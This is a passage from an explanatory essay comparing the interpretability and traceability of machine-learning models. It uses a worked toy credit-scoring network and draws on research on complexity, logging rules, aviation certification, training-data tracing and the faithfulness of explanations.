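$$h_2 = \max(0,\; 4 + 3 - 6) = 1$$
$$\text{score} = 2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$$

The network takes seven operations, counting the two comparisons with zero, while the scorecard takes three. Anyone who can do simple arithmetic can check the network's result in under a minute, so it is simulatable.

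The network is less clearly decomposable. The unit h₁ is the amount by which income exceeds debts, which any loan officer would recognise. The unit h₂ is the amount by which income and debts together exceed 60,000 euros. Lenders have no name for that quantity, and the network subtracts it from the score. If A earned 10,000 euros more, h₁ would add 2 points and h₂ would take 1 away. A person can follow all of this without knowing why a high sum of income and debts should lower someone's score.

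A's trace covers only one applicant. To trace the whole model, someone has to consider every combination of active and inactive units, where a unit is active if its value is above zero. Two units have four combinations, and in each the network reduces to a simple formula:

| Active units | Applies when | Score | Example: income and debts in euros | Example score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 6 | x₁ − 3x₂ + 6 | 40,000 and 30,000 (applicant A) | 1 |
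| Only h₁ | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ | 20,000 and 15,000 | 1 |
| Only h₂ | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 6 | 6 − x₁ − x₂ | 30,000 and 50,000 | −2 |
| Neither | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6 | 0 | 10,000 and 20,000 | 0 |

When both units are active, the formula is the same as the scorecard's, so the two models gave A the same score and the same counterfactuals. They disagreed about the applicant with an income of 20,000 euros because only h₁ is active for that applicant.

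The table also proves the bank clerk's rule of thumb for predicting the network's decisions. When h₁ is inactive, the score is never above zero, so the lender always refuses. When h₁ is active, the network subtracts the larger of 0 and x₁ + x₂ − 6, so the score is the smaller of the first two formulas in the table. The lender approves only if both formulas are at least 2, which requires x₁ to be at least 3x₂ − 4 and at least x₂ + 1. Converted to euros, these are the clerk's two conditions.

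### How the number of cases grows

This method soon becomes impractical as the network grows. Each unit is either active or inactive, so a network with n units has at most 2ⁿ cases. Ten units allow up to 1,024 cases, and a hundred allow up to about 10³⁰.

These are upper limits, and many combinations may be impossible. In a network with two inputs and one layer of units, each unit divides the possible applicants along a straight line on a graph of income against debts. Since n straight lines can cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 pieces, ten units produce at most 56 cases and a hundred at most 5,051. The limit rises steeply with the number of inputs. If the lender used ten facts about each applicant instead of two, a single layer of a hundred units could produce about 19 trillion cases.

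The trace for one applicant covers only that case, however many applicants there are, and its length grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. For large networks, even one trace is too long for a person to follow. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights needs roughly 14 billion operations. A person doing one operation per second without a break would take about 440 years to trace a single token, and about 44,000 years to trace an answer of a hundred tokens.

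Such a network is not simulatable under any sensible reading of "reasonable time". This does not settle whether it could be decomposable, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to find meanings for the intermediate results inside large networks.

### Large trees fail too

Models considered interpretable can also be too large to work through by hand. A decision tree 20 questions deep can have about a million end points. Following one applicant's path through it takes about a minute, but reading every question in the tree, at one per second, would take 12 days.

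For this reason, Lipton suggested that simulatability may have two versions, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. The large tree is simulatable by the second measure but not the first. A random forest, which combines the results of many trees, can fail both. With a thousand trees of this depth, one prediction involves 20,000 questions, which would take more than five hours at the same speed. A linear formula with a million inputs would take about 23 days.

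Lipton concludes that none of linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees is intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The lender's network is easier to follow than a tree with a million end points, because its complete behaviour fits in a four-row table.

Gambhir and colleagues hold a similar view about physics, taking it as an axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical ones only in size. They compare interpretability to the length of the shortest description of a model. Some predictions in particle physics come from established theory but involve integrals that are almost impossible to solve, so they are also hard to interpret. Physicists can still identify how such a prediction behaves in certain respects. Gambhir and colleagues count this as partial interpretability, even though it would not make the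 prediction simulatable.

If the inputs are meaningful, each question in a tree still makes sense in words even when the tree has a million end points, whereas a unit deep inside a network often does not. The choice between the two stricter demands therefore affects which models qualify as interpretable. Requiring simulatability would exclude big trees and forests along with big networks, but would allow a network as small as the lender's. Requiring decomposability could allow the big tree and might exclude even the lender's network because of h₂.

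### Following every step without understanding the model

Some philosophers doubt that working through a model's steps is enough to understand it. Paul Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replies that people can already read a program's logs after it has finished, so speed is not the obstacle. But there could be so many steps that checking them all would take longer than a human lifetime, and someone who had the time might still not know how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result.

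Creel also objects to simulatability if it only requires following one input to its output. A program might have one easy path, such as one that leads straight to an error message, and following it would not make the rest of the program transparent. Applicant A's seven operations have the same limitation because they do not show what the network does when h₂ is inactive. Following every path may be impossible, since there may be infinitely many inputs. Creel thinks people need to know how the parts of a program relate to each other. The table of four cases shows these relations for the lender's network.

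Creel therefore separates three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm, or general procedure, a program carries out. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many different ways. Large climate models often lack functional transparency because their programmers add patches that make the software work but have no basis in theory. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists learned that they had less of it than they thought when they ran the same model in two standard software packages and found coding errors by comparing the results. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Reading the code would not reveal, for example, that cosmic rays had corrupted the memory of a balloon-borne telescope.

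Creel argues that people can have any of these without the others. With a smaller neural network, someone who has the weights and an image could trace the response of every unit. They would know how the code works in that sense, but they would lack functional transparency because they would not know why the network classifies the image correctly. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* holds that deep networks lack structural transparency as well, because it is unclear how the weights carry out whatever algorithm the network has learned. The two accounts seem to differ mainly over whether being able to read the weights counts as knowing the structure.

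Creel thinks a step-by-step trace of a network that diagnoses patients would be useless to doctors, although it might help the people who maintain the system find some kinds of error. A defender of traceability could answer that a trace is for checking a decision, which does not require insight into the model. With A's seven operations, an auditor can confirm that the lender put the right figures into the model it claims to use, but could not confirm this from a counterfactual explanation. This is a good reason to keep a trace, but it supports only the recording demand, because the auditor can have a computer repeat the operations.

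### Which questions are harder to answer about networks

Simulatability measures how long a person needs to work through a model. Computer scientists have also measured how much work a computer needs to answer questions about a model's decisions. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) examined whether the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks has a mathematical counterpart. They studied models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and called one class of models more interpretable than another for a given question if that question is computationally easier to answer for the first class.

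One of their questions is how few inputs someone would have to change to get a different output, and the answer is a form of counterfactual explanation. Another is what the smallest sufficient reason is, meaning the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. For applicant A, this set is income and debts together, because with debts of 30,000 euros A could still get the loan by earning 50,000, and with an income of 40,000 A could get it by owing only 20,000.

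A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which usually keeps it manageable. For NP-complete problems nobody knows a polynomial method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The classes coNP, Σ₂ᵖ and #P also contain problems that seem to have no polynomial method, and researchers believe that the hardest problems in the last two are harder than NP-complete ones. Barceló and colleagues obtained these results:

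| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the fewest inputs to change for a different output? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a given set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

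The first row is the easiest to explain. In a tree, an algorithm can work back from the end points to the first question, noting at each point the smallest number of changes that would lead to a different output. In a linear model, it can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the current output and change the strongest first. This ranking does not work for networks in general, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. In the lender's network, an extra 10,000 euros of income adds 1 point when both units are active, adds 2 when only h₁ is, subtracts 1 when only h₂ is, and makes no difference when neither is.

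Networks are never easier than the other two kinds of model in this table, but the last row shows that a linear model can be just as hard. Barceló and colleagues found that an efficient algorithm can still approximate the count for linear models but, under standard assumptions, not for networks. They also found evidence that depth matters. Under a further unproved assumption, and with limited weight precision, the question about the fewest changes is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

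Later research weakened the simple ranking. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. Large ensembles of decision trees were as hard as neural networks on all four questions, even when each tree was very small. Combining just two linear models made the problems they analysed intractable. Ensembles with only a few trees remained tractable for several types of explanation.

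The ranking also depends on whether the question is about one decision or all of them. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, looked for the smallest set of inputs that is sufficient for all of a model's decisions at once. This is harder than finding a sufficient reason for one decision for linear models, but easier for trees and neural networks. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, required the inputs to determine the output only with a certain average probability, measured on a fixed dataset. They proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can then find a set with no unnecessary inputs for any model, including a neural network. The equivalent problem for a single decision remains NP-hard.

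Applicants usually care about a single decision, and the results for single decisions are worse. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) examines the formula that Wachter and colleagues proposed for finding counterfactuals. It shows that, unless every NP problem can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximately optimal counterfactual for every neural network with yes-or-no inputs. This holds even for networks with a single layer of units between input and output, and even if the counterfactual may be exponentially worse than the best one. It also holds for models that average the outputs of many decision trees.

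These are worst-case results, though, and in practice quick search methods often find useful counterfactuals. Artelt and colleagues recommend looking for reasonable explanations instead of optimal ones, and they suggest that applications that need exact ones may have to avoid some types of model. They also point out that researchers know little about how hard the problem is when inputs are continuous numbers, such as incomes and debts.

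These results don't make a network's computation harder to trace. Running a network and recording each step takes time roughly proportional to its size, as it does for a linear formula. The hard problems are about what the network would do with other inputs, which someone has to know to predict and contest its decisions. If anything, the results are a warning to those who define interpretability as understandability and rely on counterfactual explanations to provide it.

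The results also apply to whole classes of models, and little follows from them about any particular one. The lender's network belongs to a hard class, yet its four-row table is enough to answer every question an applicant could ask. The tree with a million end points belongs to a class for which most of the questions are easy, but only for a computer. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and they do not claim that theirs is the right one.

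In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) interpret legal principles such as transparency and the right to explanation as requirements for traceable decisions, and ask when a digital computer can guarantee correct ones. They found that for some classification problems with real-number inputs, every possible algorithm gets at least one case wrong, however long it runs. The problem disappears if all the numbers have a fixed number of decimal places, but no algorithm can always determine which rounded values faithfully represent the original problem. Since the limit applies to every algorithm and concerns whether the answers are correct, it gives no reason to think that a neural network's steps are harder to follow than another program's.

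## Other things called traceability: logs, requirements and training data

Auditors, safety engineers and lawmakers also ask for "traceability", but they often want something other than the path of a computation from input to output. The word has three other common meanings, and a deep neural network can satisfy some of them much more easily than others:

| Notion | What it records | Who needs it | Can a deep network satisfy it? |
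|---|---|---|---|
| Logging traceability | Data, software versions and events, such as inputs, outputs and human interventions | Auditors, regulators and accident investigators | Yes |
| Requirements traceability | Links from each safety requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it | Safety engineers and certification authorities | Partly: the links can reach the training data and test results, but not individual weights |
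| Training-data traceability | Links from an output to the training examples behind it | Developers, researchers and users checking a model's claims | Partly: software can find matching text if the data is available, but finding the examples that caused an output is much harder |

### Logs of what happened

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines that treated traceability as part of transparency. PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project, restates them as saying that developers should document the datasets and processes behind a system's decisions, including how they gathered and labelled the data and which algorithms they used. Developers should also document the decisions, so that someone can later find out why one was wrong. But the guidelines' next paragraph, on explainability, requires that people can understand and "trace" a system's decisions.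 This is closer to following a computation than to keeping records, so the guidelines use the word in two senses.

Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes interpretability (how a model works or how it produced an output) from transparency (how people designed, tested and govern the system) and traceability (the evidence an investigator needs). Mittelstadt points out that nobody can compute an explanation after the event without the right data. If the lender had recorded only that it refused applicant A, and not the income and debts it entered, it could not work out a counterfactual explanation when A complained.

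Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The stated purpose is "a level of traceability of the functioning" of the system. The article requires only the recording of events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system both after it goes on the market and in use. This doesn't require tracing the system's computation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

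The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working out the details in a draft standard, prEN 18229, which now has three parts, covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The logging part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, a stage called the enquiry. The transparency part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* also has a "prEN" number, which marks a draft. The human oversight part, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is a draft too, and Germany's standards institute dates its edition to September 2026.

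The logging part refers to another draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which national bodies voted on between November 2025 and February 2026. Under this international draft, a log entry can contain the time, the component that produced the entry, the type of event, its content and its severity. The draft's "Traceability" clause begins with timestamps and recommends that log entries follow the order of the events where possible. For applicant A, an entry might show the time, the model version, an income of 40,000 euros, debts of 30,000, a score of 1 and a refusal, and it would look much the same if the lender used a network with billions of weights.

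Article 12 itself provides a good example of a fully logged black box. It sets a minimum log for remote biometric identification, which includes systems that compare faces in camera footage with a database. The log must contain:

- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Suppose such a system matches a passer-by to a wanted person and the police stop the wrong man. Investigators can use the log to retrieve the image, check whether the database was out of date and question the officers who confirmed the match. They cannot tell from the log why the network treated the two faces as the same, and even a full trace of the network's computation would be too long for them to follow. The minimum log also omits the input data from searches that found no match, so it would be little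 help in finding out why the system missed someone.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* describes a different weakness, which it calls the *interaction-trace gap*. Logs usually record inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion between people and the system, for example over who was supposed to check a result. The paper therefore argues that such logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks.

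### Links from requirements to code

In safety engineering, traceability usually means a chain of links between a system's requirements and the parts that meet them. Engineers follow standards such as DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) explains that a link can be as simple as a code comment giving the number of the requirement that the code meets.

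Many requirements are too general to link directly to code, so engineers first break them down. DO-178C calls the results low-level requirements, and they must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. The links should run in both directions so that engineers can find code that no requirement calls for, which may do something unwanted, as well as requirements that somebody may have forgotten to implement.

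Suppose the lender requires its model to refuse anyone whose debts exceed their income. In the small network, an engineer can link this requirement to the unit h₁, which is inactive for such applicants, so the lender always refuses them. But no requirement explains why the other unit, h₂, is there, and a reviewer would want to know. The scorecard's arithmetic is easy to follow, but no part of it meets the requirement. It gives someone with an income of 10,000 euros and debts of 15,000 a score of 2.5, and the lender approves the loan.

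Engineers cannot normally do this for a deep network. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that people use deep networks because they can't break the task down themselves. If engineers could turn "recognise pedestrians" into low-level requirements, they could write the program by hand. So the difficulty comes more from the task than from the network. Training also produces numbers in memory instead of lines of code, and Aravantinos and Diehl thought it impossible at the time to interpret a single neuron's role. Software could link each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, but a reviewer would not understand the links.

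They propose two substitutes. One is a "domain coverage model", which divides the conditions a system must handle into smaller categories. For a car that has to recognise obstacles in towns, the categories might include one-way streets and roundabouts. Engineers would link every training image to a category and every category to a requirement, which would help them notice situations the data doesn't cover.

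The other substitute traces the engineers' decisions. Since engineers develop networks by trial and error, they would link each version to the previous one and show by an agreed measure that it was better. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by submitting only the final version and claiming to have got it right the first time.

A safety conference rejected their paper, and they published the anonymous reviews with it. One reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. This lack of assurance is a serious problem because a link from a roundabout photograph to a requirement shows why the photograph is in the dataset, but not what the network learned from it.

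*Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) lists three places where traceability links could end in self-driving cars: a "safety cage" around the opaque network, a human-interpretable model of the network, or the examples that developers use to train and test it.

### What aviation authorities accept instead

Aviation regulators and standards bodies agree that the usual links between requirements and design break in learned systems. Slides on the draft standard *ARP6983 / ED-324*, from a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), describe a machine's low-level design as "not directly traceable to functional needs". The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), likewise told Asian and Pacific authorities that breaking down requirements may not fully describe how a learned system behaves.

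Engineers normally measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, but this measure also becomes much less useful for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

EASA proposed "learning assurance" as the replacement in its 2024 concept paper. Developers still set requirements for the system as a whole, but below that level they have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They need evidence that the data is correct and representative, that the model performs well on data it has not seen, and that it remains reliable in all foreseeable conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers should also document the whole process from raw data to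 finished model, so that engineers and auditors can look for the causes of anomalies. This links requirements to data and test results, but still not to particular weights.

EASA does not yet accept this approach for the most critical functions. Aviation software is graded from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. The 2024 paper initially excludes machine learning at levels A and B, and the committee's draft standard goes no higher than level C. The draft also covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use. The committee aimed to publish it in June 2026.

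EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In June 2026 it opened a new draft of the concept paper for comment (EASA, 2026). The draft now also covers reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and operations where no human is present.

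In the United States, the FAA, the federal aviation regulator, prefers to apply existing safety requirements and learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe a Collins tool that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. The FAA and Collins agreed on how evidence about the network's design, operating conditions, training and test results could satisfy the rules. They chose an easy case, since the tool is at level D and the pilot makes the decision. The FAA is also concerned that the joint committee's draft concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on evaluating the finished product.

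Britain's military regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, recommends reducing how much depends on AI. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) suggests adding safety monitors, similar to the safety cage and built with traditional techniques, to keep the whole system's behaviour within limits. Engineers can link a safety requirement to the monitor's code in the usual way, even if nobody can do the same for the network.

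### Links from outputs to training data

Training-data traceability concerns where a model's behaviour came from. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches a language model's training data for passages from its answers. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data is open. For one of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It has five steps:

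1. Find the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. The tool multiplies together how common each token is, so long passages with rare words come out lowest and stay in.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages and combine extracts from the same document.
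5. Rank the documents by how closely their wording matches the user's question and the whole answer.

To make the search fast, the software sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. It can then look up where a piece of the answer would belong in this order, and one of the two neighbouring entries must contain the longest match. The search took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

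In one example, a model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool found the same words in the training data, and the user could open a document containing them to judge whether its source was reliable. In another, a model solved a math competition problem, and one line of its working, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, also appeared in the training data.

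Neither match proves that the document caused the output. The model could have learned about the Space Needle from pages with different wording, and it could have worked out the 210 without memorising that line. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

OLMoTrace can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. Each new name interrupts a word-for-word match, leaving short fragments that many documents share. For extracts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked, but it did better than the rival on seven-token extracts.

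Other researchers look directly for the training documents that caused an output. *TRAK* (2023) uses a test in which researchers train a language model further on a set of abstracts and pick out the facts it gets right only afterwards. A tracing method should then find the abstracts that express those facts. This test is indirect, because an abstract can state a fact without being the one the model learned it from. Retraining the model without that abstract would give better evidence, but repeating this for many documents would take an enormous amount of computation with a large model. Liu and colleagues note that influence functions, an older way of estimating causes, already require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

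Even if the lender could identify the past borrowers whose records most influenced its model, applicant A would learn only where the weights came from. Someone would still have to follow the computation to find out how those weights turned A's income and debts into a refusal.

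## How each definition holds up in experiments

Researchers have tested the expectations behind both definitions and found them too optimistic. People who want traceability usually expect that anyone who can see a model's steps will understand the model better. Those who are content with understandability rely on explanations that make sense without the steps, and they expect these explanations to be true of the model, which they must be to be useful.

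### Showing people the weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people without special expertise estimated apartments' selling prices, most of them with a model's help. The models were linear formulas like the lender's scorecard. Some participants saw the weights, including $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only a box labelled "model". The model had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. The researchers had adjusted the two models to make the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in how the groups behaved came from what the screen showed them.

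The first experiment had 1,250 participants, a fifth of whom had no model. They practised on ten New York apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, participants with a model guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then gave their own estimate.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions most accurately. The groups' average errors differed by up to $129,000 on apartments that sold for about $1.2 million. But people who saw all eight weights of the larger model guessed worse than the other three groups did on average, even though two of those groups saw no weights.

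Seeing the model's weights did not help participants catch its mistakes. The last apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet, and both models overpriced it at $1.5 million because they gave bathrooms a large weight. The researchers expected people who could see that weight to be more likely to notice the error, but they stayed closer to the model's price than people with a black box did. Those who saw the two-input model's weights estimated $1.48 million on average. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

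In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. They tested this on another 800 people by showing some of them a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the weights again did worse at correcting the price than people who had a black box, but they did equally well when they got the warning.

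Simplicity may not help with other tasks either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* found that people can predict the output of a short formula more easily, but *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of inputs in an explanation affects how well people pick the more accurate of two models.

### Working through a model by hand

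In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested simulatability by having 1,000 people run models themselves. Each participant received a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted into a probability. The inputs had names like "a" and "b" so that nobody could use outside knowledge. For the regression and the network, participants followed a worksheet through every multiplication and addition to a yes-or-no answer.

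The participants then had to say what the model would answer if one input changed slightly. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. Guessing would have been right half the time on either task. These are the results for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had really tried:

| Model | Ran the model correctly | Predicted the effect of the change | Did both |
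|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

As a group, people could follow the network's steps to its output slightly better than chance, but their 54% accuracy in predicting the effect of a small change was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Creel's objection that someone can follow a computation without understanding how its parts work together seems to describe them well. The regression was not significantly easier to run than the network, but people were significantly better at predicting how it would respond to a small change.

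People had only modest success even at running the models. If everyone either worked out the answer or guessed, a score of 60% means only one person in five worked it out. For the tree, slightly more than half would have worked it out.

Slack and colleagues also counted the basic operations a computer performs to run each model. By their count, a path through five levels of a tree takes 17 operations, and one through ten levels takes 32. People needed more time as the count rose, sometimes over half an hour for a network. Their accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for trees, but showed no clear trend for the other two models.

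Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggests that people struggle beyond about 100 operations. No other model in the study was that large, so the cause could be size or some other property of networks. Either way, the limit is far below the billions of operations a language model needs for a single token.

These results count against the idea that a visible mechanism brings understanding by itself. The best counterargument is that the participants were amateurs who judged one case after another, and nobody asked them to inspect the model for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that experts or other kinds of model might give different results. An auditor with a week to study the model's weights might ask whether a third bathroom really adds $350,000 to the price of a tiny apartment, while an auditor who couldn't see the weights would have to think of testing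 such an apartment first.

### Applicant B

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. An explanation can match exactly what the model computed for one person and still mislead everyone else, as with the lender's two models.

Both models refused applicant A, and both would have approved A with 10,000 euros more income or about 3,333 euros less debt. From this, A could reasonably conclude that debt counts three times as much as income. Now applicant B applies, with an income of 10,000 euros and debts of 10,000, so both inputs are 1:

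$$\text{scorecard: } 1 - 3 \times 1 + 6 = 4$$
$$\text{network: } 2 \times \max(0,\; 1 - 1) - \max(0,\; 1 + 1 - 6) = 0$$

The threshold is 2, so the scorecard approves B but the network refuses. The network would approve B with 10,000 euros more income or 10,000 euros less debt, so debt no longer counts three times as much as income. A's conclusion holds for A under both models, but not for B under the network.

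Explanations can also fail to match the very decision they are supposed to explain.

### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

Image classifiers are often explained with saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that supposedly mattered to the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether such maps depend on the network at all. One test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

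Guided Backpropagation, which traces influence backwards through the network and discards negative values, produced almost the same picture of a bird whether the weights were trained or random. Guided GradCAM, which builds on it, also failed this test. The plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes with each pixel, passed, and so did GradCAM, which marks the regions that mattered in one of the network's last layers.

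In the maps from two other methods, the values changed sign more or less at random, but a person could still make out the bird.

In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. These networks had learned no real connection between images and labels, so they could only guess about new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. The maps from the failing methods looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without a trained model. People had found the maps convincing because they would have looked at the outlines themselves.

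Later researchers used the tests to improve the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that heatmaps from relevance propagation still showed a bird even when several groups of layers had random weights. A modified version of the method removed much of the bird from the heatmaps. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that every one that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to a newer type of image network.

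A saliency method that fails a test of whether its maps depend on the model's weights cannot be faithful to the model. Passing is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Explanations that contradict each other

If several methods explain the same decision and give different answers, they cannot all be right about what mattered most. Feature attribution methods, which give each input a number for its contribution to the output, often do this. Here are four of them applied to applicant A:

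- The gradient is the change in the score for each extra 10,000 euros of an input.
- Gradient × Input multiplies that by the input's value.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline applicant, here one with no income and no debts. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to A, then multiplies by how far each input has moved.
- SHAP starts from the same baseline and switches in A's income and debts one at a time, in both possible orders. It averages the change in the score that each one causes.

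| Method | Network: income | Network: debt | Scorecard: income | Scorecard: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Gradient × Input | 4 | −9 | 4 | −9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.4 | −6.4 | 4 | −9 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | −3.5 | 4 | −9 |

On the scorecard, all four methods rank debt above income. On the network, two rank debt first and two rank income first, although both models give A the same score and respond in the same way to small changes. The arithmetic is correct throughout. The gradient describes what happens close to A, while the last two methods also depend on how the network treats people with much lower incomes and debts.

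In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 had often found that different methods' explanations disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan under one method and against refusing it under another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, they compared the eleven words each method ranked highest. In most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of those words had the same rank in both lists. For images, the pixel-by-pixel correlation between two gradient-based methods was 0.001. LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour near one input, agreed closely with a version of SHAP when both worked on larger patches of the image, with a correlation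 of 0.90. On tabular data, the disagreement was at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression. This is consistent with what happened with applicant A.

In a follow-up survey, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

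*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would reduce some confusion for data scientists, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### A theorem about feature attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods can be no better than guessing. Suppose someone wants to know whether a model's score rises or falls when an applicant's income goes up a little, and has only the attribution to go by. Call "rises" the starting hypothesis. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping this hypothesis for a model whose score rises, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it for a model whose score falls, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem says that, whatever rule the person uses to read the attribution,

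$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, so a coin already reaches this limit. The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- They are complete, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- They are linear, which means that if a model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

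SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and people often cite them as reasons to trust these methods.

The proof also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case in question and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. It further assumes that the class of models can combine any behaviour of interest near the case with different behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models cannot.

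Under these assumptions, one can hold a model's behavior near an applicant fixed and change its behavior elsewhere to produce any attribution value. A model whose score rises with income near the applicant can therefore have the same attribution as one whose score falls.

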